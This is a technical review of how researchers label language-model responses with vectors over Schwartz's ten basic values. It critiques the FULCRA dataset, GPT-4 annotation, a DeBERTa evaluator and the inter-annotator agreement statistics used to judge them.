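# Labelling language-model outputs with value vectors: methods and reliability

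## Basic values, value vectors and how agreement is measured

A value vector is a list of numbers that records how a text relates to each of a fixed set of values, such as security, tradition or personal achievement. Researchers assign these vectors to a large language model's responses and average them into a profile of what the model appears to value. The set of values usually comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which he developed from surveys of people. The labeller, which assigns the numbers, can be a person, a general-purpose model given a prompt, or a smaller model fine-tuned (trained further) for the task.

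Research on this method repeatedly addresses whether another labeller would give the same text the same numbers, and whether the labels show anything about values the model holds, beyond those a reader can find in its sentences. The method needs consistent labels to work, but consistency alone doesn't show that they reflect values the model holds.

Researchers began labelling models' ordinary responses with a general set of values because this seemed to avoid the problems of two earlier approaches. Developers had mostly described good behaviour through lists of risks, such as hate speech or privacy violations. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Value FULCRA*, object that such lists are tied to problems people have already noticed, and often to one culture. Other researchers had given models psychological questionnaires designed for people, but a model's answers change with the wording of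 the prompt. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, add that models often answer closed questions differently from how they write freely, and that the free writing matters more in practice.

### Schwartz's ten values

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz treats values as desirable goals that apply across situations and guide people's lives. A value such as obedience may matter at work, at school and among friends, whereas an attitude concerns one thing, such as a tax or a political party. He derives ten basic values from three universal human requirements: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the need to hold back impulses that would hurt others, so that people can deal smoothly with each other.

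| Higher-order group | Basic value | Central goal | Some specific items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting for oneself | freedom, creativity |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | daring, a varied life |
| Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | enjoying life |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success through competence that others recognise | ambitious, capable |
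| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | wealth, authority |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | family security, social order |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break norms | politeness, obedient |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | devout, humble |
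| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | helpful, loyal |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | social justice, equality |

The ten basic values are divided into more than 50 specific items. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) assigns an item to a basic value when acting on the item promotes that value's goal. Schwartz's original survey has 56 or 57 items, depending on the version, and respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives. Yao and colleagues use a list of 58. The items help with labelling because "family security" is easier to look for in a text than "security" in general.

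The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the values at its two ends, universalism and self-direction, are also neighbours. Neighbouring values rest on similar motives, and one action can often serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement is opposite benevolence, for example, because pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping someone who needs one's time. Two broad oppositions summarise the arrangement: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Hedonism belongs partly to two groups, so a researcher who reports results by group has to choose one. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) counts it under openness to change and states that this is a convention.

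The evidence for the circle comes from multidimensional scaling, a technique that plots survey items with similar patterns of ratings near each other. Schwartz reports analyses of 210 samples from 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents, that support both the ten values and their order around the circle. He also had local researchers in 18 countries add items they thought were missing, and these grouped with the existing ten values.

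The values are less sharply separated than they appear in the table. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many values as is useful, and a later version of the theory divides it into 19. It reports that all ten values were distinct in only 30% of the samples that took the original survey, compared with 79% of the large national samples, mostly from richer countries, that took a 21-item questionnaire. When neighbouring values were not distinct, usually only one pair overlapped. A labeller who confuses two neighbouring values therefore makes a smaller mistake than one who confuses opposites, and in some cases the two values may be hard to separate in people too.

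Some of these borders depend on motives that a text may not reveal. Tradition and conformity both subordinate the self to outside expectations. In conformity the expectations come from people one deals with, such as parents or bosses, and in tradition they come from religious and cultural customs. Benevolence and conformity both lead to cooperative behaviour, but Schwartz holds that benevolence provides an inner motive for it, while conformity promotes it to avoid bad consequences for oneself. A labeller who sees only a chatbot's polite, helpful reply could assign it to either value.

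In this theory, people recognise all ten values and share the circular structure, but they differ in how much weight they give each value relative to the rest. For example, Israeli students used a six-point scale to rate how much they resembled people described in short portraits, and economics students averaged 3.54 on power while humanities students averaged 2.66. These priorities matter because most actions involve several values at once, and according to Schwartz the trade-off among them guides what a person does.

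### From a text to a vector

Ye and colleagues put the measurement of values in formal terms. Take a value system V = {v₁, …, vₙ} and some data D, here a text. Value measurement is then a function

f : (V, D) → w = (w₁, …, wₙ), with each wᵢ a real number.

For Schwartz's theory, n is 10. The ten values are the axes of the value space, and every labelled text is a point in it. The definition does not specify f, which could be a questionnaire, a count of value-related words, a human reader or a language model.

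Schwartz suggests that going to church might express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence for a person, at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. If +1 stands for support, −1 for opposition and 0 for no connection, a text that recommends going to church would get the vector (−1, −1, −1, 0, 0, +1, +1, +1, +1, 0), with the values in the order of the table. Yao and colleagues use this three-way coding in FULCRA, their dataset of model responses paired with value vectors.

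A number in a vector can represent relevance, stance or priority, and papers do not always distinguish them. Relevance is whether the text bears on the value at all, stance is whether the text supports or opposes it, and priority is whether the value outranks others. The church vector records relevance and stance. Its four entries of +1 do not show which of the four values matters most, or what the speaker would do if tradition and benevolence conflicted.

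A label of +1 on one response does not show how highly the model ranks that value. Advising a user to fit a smoke alarm supports security, but almost any model would give that advice, whatever value it might put first in a harder case. Schwartz raised the same problem earlier about surveys. He calls it "hazardous" to infer priorities from answers to specific opinion questions, because several values may lie behind any one opinion. A researcher who wants to do so must ask a great many of these questions, across many areas of life, and look for a consistency that may not be there.

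The procedure of Ye and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse these meanings. They define wᵢ as the relative importance of a value, but compute it from a fine-tuned model's probabilities. The model first estimates the probability that a sentence is relevant to the value. If that probability exceeds one half and the model judges that the sentence takes a side, the score is the probability of "support" minus the probability of "oppose". Otherwise, the value counts as unmeasured for that sentence. A score of 0.85 thus reflects how sure the labeller is about the stance, so a mild but clear endorsement could score as high as a passionate one.

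### Averaging and centring

Researchers build a value profile by averaging the vectors of single texts, value by value. How they treat irrelevant texts makes a large difference. Suppose a model writes 100 responses. Security is relevant to 10 of them, and the model supports it every time. Self-direction is relevant to 60, of which 40 support it and 20 oppose it. If irrelevant texts count as 0, as in the three-way coding of Yao and colleagues, security averages 0.10 and self-direction 0.20. If they are excluded, as in the procedure of Ye and colleagues, security averages 1.00 and self-direction 0.33, so the same labels rank the two values in the opposite order. An average that includes the zeros reflects both which side the model takes and how often the topic comes up, which depends heavily on the prompts the researchers chose.

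Many studies then centre the scores, a habit they inherit from questionnaire research. Centring subtracts the average of all the scores in a profile from each of them:

cᵢ = wᵢ − (w₁ + … + wₙ)/n.

Researchers centre people's scores because people use rating scales differently. If one respondent rates three values 6, 5 and 4 and another rates them 4, 3 and 2, both have centred scores of +1, 0 and −1, and therefore the same priorities. Schwartz considers a correction of this sort critical when comparing individuals or groups, because relative importance drives behaviour. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents survey scales, also recommends centred scores for comparing priorities.

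One objection to centring, made by Borg and Bardi (2016) in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, is that the discarded average can be meaningful, since a person who rates every value low may be less guided by values than others are. Centring also changes what the ratings measure. In a meta-analysis they cite, the personality trait of agreeableness correlates at −0.57 with centred ratings of power but at only −0.25 with raw ratings.

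Both points also apply to models. The average of a model's ten scores partly reflects how much value-laden material its responses contain, so a model that gives short refusals will have a different average from one that gives long explanations. Centring removes this difference, which may or may not suit the researcher's purpose. Centred scores also always sum to zero, so a rise in one value's score lowers the others even if the text expresses those values as much as before.

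### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability is how far repeated or independent labelling gives the same result. Validity is how far the labels measure what they are supposed to measure. Psychologists check validity by testing, for example, whether scores relate to each other as the theory predicts (construct validity), match an established test of the same thing (concurrent validity) or forecast behaviour (predictive validity). Unreliable labels are unlikely to be valid. But as Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, reliable labels can still be invalid, just as two witnesses who share a prejudice can agree and both be wrong. Two language models trained on similar data may well agree on wrong labels in the same way.

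The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. It is badly misleading when a label is rare, as most value labels are. Suppose two annotators are asked which of 10,000 texts express hedonism, and each independently marks a random 5% without reading any. Both will mark about 25 of the same texts (0.05 × 0.05) and leave about 9,025 of the same texts unmarked (0.95 × 0.95), so they will agree on about 9,050 texts, or 90.5%.

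Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write Aₒ for the observed agreement and Aₑ for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Then

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ).

The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and the numerator is the improvement the labellers achieved. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For the two annotators, Aₒ and Aₑ are both 0.905, so kappa is 0. If they had read the texts, still marked 5% each, and agreed on 95% of the total, kappa would be 0.045/0.095, or about 0.47. Each annotator would then have confirmed only half of the other's hedonism labels, so "95% agreement" would make the result sound better than it was.

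The correction for chance is much smaller when there are many labels and they are used evenly. Chetvergov and colleagues had pairs of people pick the main value in each of 1,000 texts, chosen so that all ten values were about equally common. Pairs agreed on 62.4% of the texts. Chance agreement in such a set is only about 10%, so kappa is 0.582. Their percent agreement is far lower than that of the pair who guessed at hedonism.

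Krippendorff's alpha does the same work from the side of disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. It estimates chance from the pooled labels of everyone, while Cohen's kappa keeps each labeller's habits separate. A small example in Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, has two observers give yes-or-no labels to ten items. They agree on six, and alpha is 0.095, barely above chance. Alpha also copes with any number of labellers and with missing labels, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. With the usual squared distance for numerical scales, a clash between −1 and +1 on a value counts four times as much as a clash between 0 and +1. This flexibility has a price, because the result now depends on the distance chosen. In another of Krippendorff's examples the same labels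 yield 0.743 if all disagreements count equally and 0.849 with squared distances.

Researchers who annotate language conventionally accept agreement coefficients above 0.8 as reliable, and somewhat lower ones in some circumstances. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, warns against relying on one overall figure. In a study he describes, four annotators rated how well a virtual character's replies fitted the conversation, with an overall alpha of 0.786. Alpha was 0.794 on replies that addressed the user's question but only 0.097, barely above chance, on evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. The annotators could tell the two kinds of reply apart, which raised the overall figure. A coefficient pooled over ten values can hide the same weakness, since labellers may agree well on security and hardly at all on stimulation. Researchers should therefore report agreement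 on value vectors separately for each value.

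## FULCRA: a dataset pairing model responses with value vectors

FULCRA contains about 20,000 responses from language models, each with a vector over Schwartz's ten values. Earlier datasets had attached these values to human writing, such as arguments and descriptions of social situations. Yao and colleagues wanted to label what models write, especially in reply to dangerous questions, and they used GPT-4 for most of the labelling. They published the study in 2024. Their 2023 preprint describes a smaller dataset of 5,000 responses, differs in method, and reaches the opposite result on one question.

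### Questions and responses

Most of FULCRA's questions are adversarial, written to provoke harmful answers. Yao and colleagues took 8,000 from BeaverTails, a dataset of such questions with model responses and safety labels, choosing them to cover all its risk categories. Another 1,700 came from the Trustworthy LLMs collection. Some questions have two responses, both from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. The other responses come from models including GPT-4, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B and Vicuna-7B.

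Adversarial questions cover only part of the value space. Responses to questions about weapons or fraud tend to discuss safety, law and harm, but rarely pleasure or novelty, so hedonism and stimulation barely appeared. To fill the gap, GPT-4 wrote 6,000 more prompts. It first listed 15 topics for each basic value, such as leisure activities for hedonism and risk-taking for stimulation. Each prompt then combined a random topic with a perspective (the user's own situation, somebody else's, or a role for the model to play) and a format, such as an unfinished story or a choice between two options. One prompt asks whether a person should take a high-paying job with long hours or a lower-paying one with more free time. The prompts were indirect because models often refused direct questions about themselves or gave neutral descriptions that revealed no leaning.

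These prompts widen the coverage, but GPT-4 wrote them from the definitions of the ten values and later used the same definitions to label the responses. It may therefore find a value more easily in these responses than in ordinary conversation, where questions aren't designed around that value.

The coverage of values also remained uneven. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common value in FULCRA appears 18.4 times as often as the least common. The ratio is 9.76 in ValueNet, an older dataset of human behaviour, and 3.69 in the paper's own benchmark.

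The preprint's dataset consists of 2,500 BeaverTails questions with two responses each, and includes none of the extra prompts. Its labels therefore describe almost exclusively how models behave when provoked.

### From items to ten values

The annotators labelled each response as opposed to (−1), unconnected to (0) or aligned with (+1) specific items, such as "family security" or "be honest", using the question only as context. Yao and colleagues then converted the item labels into labels for the ten values, on the same scale.

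The paper's description of this step has gaps. The main text describes 58 items and three labels, but the prompts for GPT-4 list 54 items, because the researchers dropped some that belong to no single basic value, such as "meaning in life". For items connected to the response, the prompts also offer four labels instead of two: "opposed", "relevant, not a major focus", "important" and "of supreme importance". The paper does not explain how the researchers merged the three positive grades. The vectors record passing mentions of a value if "relevant, not a major focus" became +1, but only main themes if it became 0.

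The paper lists which items belong to each value, and the list differs from Schwartz's in places. For example, Schwartz counts humility under tradition, but Yao and colleagues count it under conformity. Their version of tradition has only two items, respect for traditions and religious faith. A modest reply would therefore raise a model's conformity score in FULCRA and leave its tradition score unchanged.

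The most serious gap is that the paper gives no rule for labelling a response that supports one part of a value and opposes another. Suppose a response advises a user to lie to the police to protect a friend. It supports loyalty to friends and opposes honesty, and both items belong to benevolence. Adding the two labels gives 0, the same as for a response that has nothing to do with benevolence. Using only the more prominent item gives +1 or −1, depending on which one the reader finds more prominent. A 0 in FULCRA could therefore mean either that a value is absent or that the response both supports and opposes it.

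### Two answers about hitmen

Yao and colleagues illustrate their vectors with two answers to the question of how much hitmen cost. One answer warns that hiring a hitman is illegal and has serious consequences, and starts to offer help to a user in danger. The other gives a price range of $200 to $2,500 and explains what the price depends on. With the values in Schwartz's order, from self-direction to universalism, their vectors are:

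- warning: (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, +1, +1, 0, +1, 0)
- price: (0, 0, 0, +1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0)

The warning supports security, conformity and benevolence. The price list opposes security and conformity, and supports achievement. The vectors capture an obvious difference between the two answers on security and conformity, and most readers would probably agree with those labels.

The achievement label is harder to defend. The annotators' definition of achievement is "personal success through demonstrating competence according to social standards", and nothing in a price list recommends success or admires successful people. The label may have come from the item "be capable", which the prompts define as being competent, effective and efficient in various tasks. A model that answers the question has completed its task. But this concerns how the model performed, whereas the security label concerns what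 the answer would do to other people. By the same reasoning, any competent piece of work would express achievement, whatever its content.

Yao and colleagues report that achievement is more common in FULCRA's responses than the values with a social focus, and they explain that models align with it by completing tasks successfully. In the preprint they connect this pattern with the known tension between being helpful and being harmless. A high achievement score in FULCRA therefore seems to mean mostly that the model did what the user asked. That is worth measuring, but it differs from what Schwartz found in people, who want others to recognise their success, so achievement scores for models and for people in surveys measure different things.

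The benevolence label has a similar but smaller problem. Benevolence concerns people one is close to, and the user is a stranger, so the offer of help could equally be labelled universalism.

Yao and colleagues also say the contrasting values explain the motivation behind each response. The labels can't establish this, because GPT-4 inferred them from the finished text. A model could produce the warning without prioritising security if it had learned a standard refusal.

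### Five annotations and a disagreement score

GPT-4 labelled every response five times, each time with a different prompt. All five prompts explain Schwartz's theory, show examples that people had prepared, and tell GPT-4 to reason step by step before it gives its labels. They differ as follows:

1. GPT-4 picks out all the relevant items at once and labels them.
2. It works through the items in two batches, one for openness to change and self-enhancement, the other for conservation and self-transcendence.
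3. It goes down the whole list and labels every item in turn, including the irrelevant ones.
4. It plays the part of an expert in psychology and sociology.
5. It receives the items in a different order, because a model's judgements can depend on an item's position in a list.

A majority vote over the five annotations then determines the label for each value. This gives some protection against errors caused by the wording of any one prompt, but much less than five independent labellers would, because the same model produced all five annotations from the same definitions. If GPT-4 mistakenly counts answering a question as achievement, it will probably do so under all five prompts, and the error will survive the vote.

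To decide which responses needed a human check, Yao and colleagues computed a disagreement score, θ. For each of the five annotations, they added up its distances from the majority vector over the ten values, and then averaged the five sums:

θ = (1/5) Σⱼ Σᵢ |vᵢ − vᵢ⁽ʲ⁾|,

where vᵢ is the majority label for value i and vᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the label in annotation j. They call θ a variance, but it is an average absolute distance. A response went to human reviewers if θ was greater than 0.8.

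The price list for hitmen has majority labels of +1 for achievement and −1 for security and conformity. Suppose three of the five annotations match these labels exactly, a fourth gives achievement 0 (a distance of 1), and the fifth gives security +1 (a distance of 2). Then θ = (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5 = 0.6, so no human looks at the response, even though one annotation labelled a price list for murder as supporting security.

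The threshold also lets through more troubling cases, as these constructed examples show:

| Disagreement among the five annotations | Total distance | θ | Human review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misses achievement, another reverses security | 3 | 0.6 | No |
| Three give +1 on security and two give −1, with full agreement elsewhere | 4 | 0.8 | No |
| Five values have majority +1, and on each of them one annotation gives 0 | 5 | 1.0 | Yes |

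In the middle row, GPT-4's labels are split almost evenly over whether the response supports or opposes security, and the majority label goes into the dataset unchecked. In the bottom row, three people have to review the response even though every value has a four-to-one majority. The score adds up small disagreements across the vector, so it tends to select responses that touch on many values. A rule that flagged any value whose labels had opposite signs would have caught the split in the middle row, which is the worse problem.

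Five votes among three labels can also tie, for instance with two for +1, two for 0 and one for −1. The paper gives no rule for this case either. If the annotations agree on the other nine values, θ is at most 0.8 whichever label wins, so a reviewer would not see such a tie.

In the preprint, Yao and colleagues calculated the score differently, dividing the total distance by five times |v| without stating whether |v| means the length of the vector or the size of its entries. They call this score, θ, a measure of consistency and send responses below 0.6 to reviewers. Unlike the published version, this rule has the direction wrong if taken literally, because the formula gives low scores when the annotations agree and reviewers would therefore get the easy cases.

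The three reviewers had all studied Schwartz's theory and held at least a master's degree in psychology or a related social science. They saw each response with GPT-4's majority labels, revised the labels, and settled the final ones by consensus. They earned $14 an hour and reviewed 25 to 30 responses an hour, which averages a little over two minutes each. Yao and colleagues don't report how many of the 20,000 responses crossed the threshold, but they state that GPT-4 generated most of the annotations.

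### The check of 200 responses

People saw only some of FULCRA's labels, so the evidence for the dataset's quality comes from a separate two-part check of 200 responses.

In the first part, GPT-4 and the human annotators each labelled the responses from scratch. When GPT-4 repeated the task with the same prompt, its consistency reached 90%. Across different prompts it was around 75%, which Yao and colleagues describe as similar to or even higher than the consistency among people. The preprint reported lower figures of just over 80% for the same prompt and, across prompts, 0.65 for items and 0.72 for the ten values.

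In the second part, the annotators reviewed GPT-4's majority labels. All three accepted more than 85% of the labels on responses with θ below 0.8, and 75% on responses with a higher θ. At least one annotator accepted about 92% of the labels on the low-θ responses.

The gap between 85% and 75% is useful evidence that θ partly works, since people objected more often where GPT-4's annotations disagreed. Requiring all three annotators to accept a label is also a demanding standard. In other respects, the figures are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

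None of them corrects for chance agreement, which matters because most entries in a value vector are zero. Together, the two vectors for the hitmen question have 14 zeros, four +1s and two −1s. If labellers used the labels at those rates (70%, 20% and 10%), they would agree by chance on 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of entries. An observed agreement of 75% would then give a kappa of 0.46, and 90% would give 0.78. This assumes that "consistency" means the share of matching entries, but the paper does not define the word. If it means the share of whole vectors that match, 75% would be a far stronger result.

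*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), a later study, did correct for chance agreement. Three people marked which of Schwartz's values were present in 200 model responses. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.415.

Zeros inflate the acceptance rates too. Suppose a typical vector has three nonzero labels, and reviewers accept all seven zeros without much thought, since few people would dispute that a warning about hitmen has nothing to do with stimulation. An acceptance rate of 85% over the ten labels would then mean an average of 1.5 rejections per response, all among the three nonzero labels, so reviewers would have rejected half of those. The true rejection rate for nonzero labels may be much lower, but the paper doesn't report it.

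The reviewers also saw GPT-4's labels before judging them. A person who reads "conformity: +1" beside a polite refusal may accept it as reasonable without having thought of it alone. Yao and colleagues report that people agreed with each other notably more when they started from GPT-4's labels, and take this as a sign that the labels helped. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer, would have the same effect, and their results are consistent with it. If all three reviewers accepted about 85% of the labels and at least one accepted about 92%, they were divided on only about 7%, although people working from scratch had reached a consistency of roughly 75% or less. The 92% figure is also weak because a single lenient reviewer is enough to pass a label. If three reviewers independently decided by tossing a coin, 87.5% of labels would get at least one approval on average.

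The first part of the check could have avoided the anchoring problem, because people and GPT-4 labelled the same 200 responses separately. The researchers report how consistent each set of labels was, but not how often GPT-4's labels matched the human ones, which is what a user of the dataset most needs to know.

For comparison, *MAVEN* (2026), which scores images and text on social values such as peace, equity and justice, measured agreement among eight people who scored 600 items without seeing the machine's labels. It reported Fleiss' kappa for each of its six dimensions, ranging from 0.757 to 0.878. MAVEN covers different values and materials, so FULCRA's labels might not do as well under the same procedure.

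Han and colleagues tested FULCRA's labels against people's own values. They took 20 responses at random and asked 40 people per response how likely they would be to answer as the chatbot did. The same people filled in a questionnaire about their values. The reasoning was that if a response expresses security, people who value security should be more inclined to give it. People's ratings correlated meaningfully with at least one value for 11 of the 20 responses, but the value matched FULCRA's label for only two of the 20 (10%). Han and colleagues conclude that the labels probably reflect the annotators' biases and stereotypes.

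That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Each response was tested for correlation with ten values at the 5% significance level. If the tests were independent, about eight of the 20 responses would show at least one significant correlation by chance, so 11 is not many, and some of the correlations that failed to match FULCRA's labels were probably noise. The method also works poorly for adversarial questions. Almost everyone would refuse to quote a price for a murder, whatever they value most, and no correlation can appear when everyone gives the same answer. The test does show that the values a reader sees in a response can differ from the values of the people who would give it. FULCRA's labels describe the values a reader sees, and its check of 200 responses did not test whether people with those values would give those responses.

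### Safe and unsafe responses

To show that the vectors capture something important about behaviour, Yao and colleagues plotted 500 labelled responses with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while keeping similar points close together. Safe and unsafe responses formed clearly separate regions. Safe responses tended to support security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, while unsafe ones tended to oppose these values. Responses with the same type of risk also clustered together. For example, illegal activity was strongly associated with security, and bias and toxicity with universalism.

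The separation in the plot is partly a product of the labelling. An annotator will mark instructions for a crime as opposed to security and social norms because they are instructions for a crime. The value label and the safety label are then based on the same observation, so they can be expected to agree. The plot is a reasonable test that the labels aren't random, but showing that basic values explain safety would require a case where the values predicted something that a reader could not already tell from how harmful the response was.

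The researchers give an example of a risk missing from existing safety lists, which they call workplace manipulation. A user mentions having to work through the weekend to catch up with the team and promises to work hard. The model calls this commendable and offers tips on efficiency. The reply's vector has +1 for achievement and −1 for self-direction and security, which the researchers argue exposes the risk. A broad set of values can describe a reply that fits no category of harm, but this is a single example that the researchers picked themselves, and its labels are open to dispute. The user had already decided to work, so a reader could just as well see the reply as respecting that choice and label self-direction +1.

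### The trained evaluator

Labelling each response five times with GPT-4 is slow and expensive, so Yao and colleagues trained a smaller model, which they call an evaluator, to label responses instead. It takes the definition of one value, the question and the response, and returns a score from −1 to +1. Running it once for each of the ten values produces the vector. They compared several base models and chose DeBERTa-Large, which processes text but does not generate it. DeBERTa-Large matched FULCRA's labels 87.0% of the time and outperformed the much larger Llama2-7B. The researchers also used the evaluator as a reward signal for training a chatbot, a method they call BaseAlign.

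The preprint and the published version both report accuracy for each value, in per cent:

| Basic value | Preprint, Llama2-7B | Preprint, DeBERTa-Large | Published version, DeBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 76.5 | 76.0 | 82.8 |
| Stimulation | 94.4 | 95.2 | 95.9 |
| Hedonism | 93.5 | 94.1 | 95.8 |
| Achievement | 78.9 | 78.4 | 84.6 |
| Power | 90.7 | 89.4 | 92.4 |
| Security | 71.6 | 69.1 | 77.5 |
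| Conformity | 76.7 | 73.0 | 80.4 |
| Tradition | 96.3 | 95.5 | 98.1 |
| Benevolence | 63.0 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| Universalism | 89.8 | 87.6 | 91.2 |
| Overall | 83.2 | 82.7 | 87.0 |

The evaluator scores highest on tradition, stimulation and hedonism, but probably because these values are rare, since a model that always outputs 0 is nearly always correct about a rare value. Even OPT-1.3B, the weakest model in the published comparison, scored 95.1% on hedonism and 95.3% on tradition in its regression version, though it reached only 56.9% on security and 56.4% on universalism. The overall figure is the average of all ten value scores, so the high scores on rare values raise it. On security and benevolence, which matter most for telling safe answers from unsafe ones, the chosen evaluator did not match the labels on more than one response in five.

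These are also accuracies against FULCRA's own labels, most of which came from GPT-4. They show that a small model can imitate GPT-4's labelling fairly well, including any tendency to label a completed task as achievement. The evaluator was trained on Alpaca-7B's responses, but its accuracy held up on new material. It scored 88.0% on LLaMA2-7B's responses and 85.4% on prompts from another safety collection, but only 83.3% on GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses.

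It isn't clear which data the evaluator was trained on. The main text describes training on Alpaca-7B's responses to BeaverTails questions, which would exclude the 6,000 prompts that GPT-4 wrote to cover hedonism and stimulation. An appendix instead describes training on 80% of the whole dataset. If the main text is right, the evaluator learned those two of its ten values from questions that seldom involve them.

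The best evidence that a FULCRA evaluator agrees with human judgement comes from outside the original team. Chetvergov and colleagues compared a version of the evaluator with the majority view of their three annotators on which values were present in 91 of the 200 labelled responses. It reached an F1 score of 0.806, a measure that combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the human labels it found. This was the closest match of the labellers they tested, but the sample was small, and a rival that scored 0.629 was tested on all 200 responses.

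They also found that the evaluator marked several values as active in 95.7% of the free answers they collected, and that the typical gap between its two highest scores was 0.00024. The scores are this close because FULCRA assigns +1 to every value that a response supports, which trains the model to push all of those scores towards the same maximum. The scores can indicate which values are present in a response, but ranking the top two would be close to arbitrary.

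### Refusals and the ranking of models

Yao and colleagues then used the evaluator to compare the value profiles of several chatbots on more than 1,500 adversarial questions. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower than LLaMA2-7B on security, conformity and benevolence. The researchers read the responses and found the main reason was that the GPT models tended simply to refuse, while LLaMA2-7B refused but also added safety reminders and suggested legal alternatives.

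A value vector describes what a response expresses, and a one-line refusal expresses very little. If a user asks how to hire a hitman and the model replies only that it can't help, a labeller may find no mention of law, danger or anyone's welfare, and leave most values at 0. A longer refusal that mentions them gets +1 on several values. When researchers average the vectors with zeros included, the terse model scores lower on security, even though it refused just as firmly. If they excluded the zeros, many bare refusals would drop out of the average.

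When Yao and colleagues call the longer answer more aligned with human welfare, they are judging the quality of the response. That judgement is defensible, since a person in danger may well benefit from a reference to legal help, but it doesn't show that LLaMA2-7B gave security a higher priority than GPT-4 did. A developer could raise a model's score by adding the same warning to every refusal.

The preprint ranked the models in the opposite order. On 500 adversarial questions, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 did best and Vicuna-13B did worst. Llama2-13B also scored below the GPT models on the values linked to safety. The question set, the evaluator (first Llama2-7B, then DeBERTa-Large) and the safety scores used for comparison all changed between the versions. The published version does not mention the reversal, so readers cannot tell which change caused it. The models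 are long out of date, and their scores are now only of historical interest.

The reversal still matters for the method because Yao and colleagues cite the ranking in both versions as evidence that the evaluator works. Each time, they point to the agreement between its value scores and separate safety scores. But one version ranks the GPT models above the Llama family and the other ranks the same models below it, and the safety scores agreed with both rankings. In the published version, the evaluator and the safety scorer were also both trained on BeaverTails data, so a shared tendency to score refusals with warnings highly could explain some of their agreement.

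## How far people agree when they label values in text

Researchers usually judge an automatic labeller, such as FULCRA's evaluator, by how often it matches human labels. If two careful readers see different values in the same text, the model cannot match both, so a low score may reflect their disagreement as much as the model's errors.

In several studies, people labelled values in arguments, news, interviews and social-media posts. Their chance-corrected agreement mostly fell between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the conventional threshold of 0.8.

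### The studies and their figures

The best-known datasets consist of short arguments. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, gathered 5,270 of them, mostly from a US collection on controversial topics. Three crowdworkers read each argument and considered 54 specific values, such as "have privacy" or "be polite". For each value, they answered yes or no to whether someone making the argument, if asked why its point was good, might reply that it is good to have that value. The crowdworkers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha and averaged over the values, was 0.49.

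Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, added 4,780 arguments for ValueEval, a public competition in detecting values automatically. They used the same questions and 13 of the original 27 main annotators, but alpha was only 0.41. Some of the new arguments came from Islamic religious texts and newspaper editorials, which may have been harder to label, although about 70% came from the same sources as before. The two figures may also not be strictly comparable, because the paper describes the later one only as "overall" agreement.

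*ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest dataset, in which 66 annotators with research experience in values labelled news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. They marked passages that expressed any of the 19 values in the later version of Schwartz's theory. Agreement (alpha) was 0.486 for the 19 values and 0.546 after the researchers merged them into the basic ten.

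These figures count only passages that both annotators marked, with at least half of the words in common. They measure how far experts agree on which value a passage expresses, and leave out cases where only one expert saw a value. Kiesel and colleagues' figure includes such cases, so the experts' slightly higher alpha does not show that they agreed more than the crowdworkers.

Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, asked people whether posts on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, expressed any value at all. Fleiss' kappa was 0.44 among crowdworkers and 0.53 among experts. People thus seem to disagree about as much on whether a text expresses a value as on which value it expresses. A full value vector requires both decisions, so agreement on it is probably lower than on either one alone.

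The longest texts were transcripts of 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, anxieties and families, used in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026). Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, independently picked the most prominent values in each interview from 58 specific items. The researchers mapped these items to the ten basic values, then took the top three by majority vote. Alpha was 0.389.

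In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly posts on X expressed each of 19 values. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two people order the 19 values, averaged 0.201 between raters.

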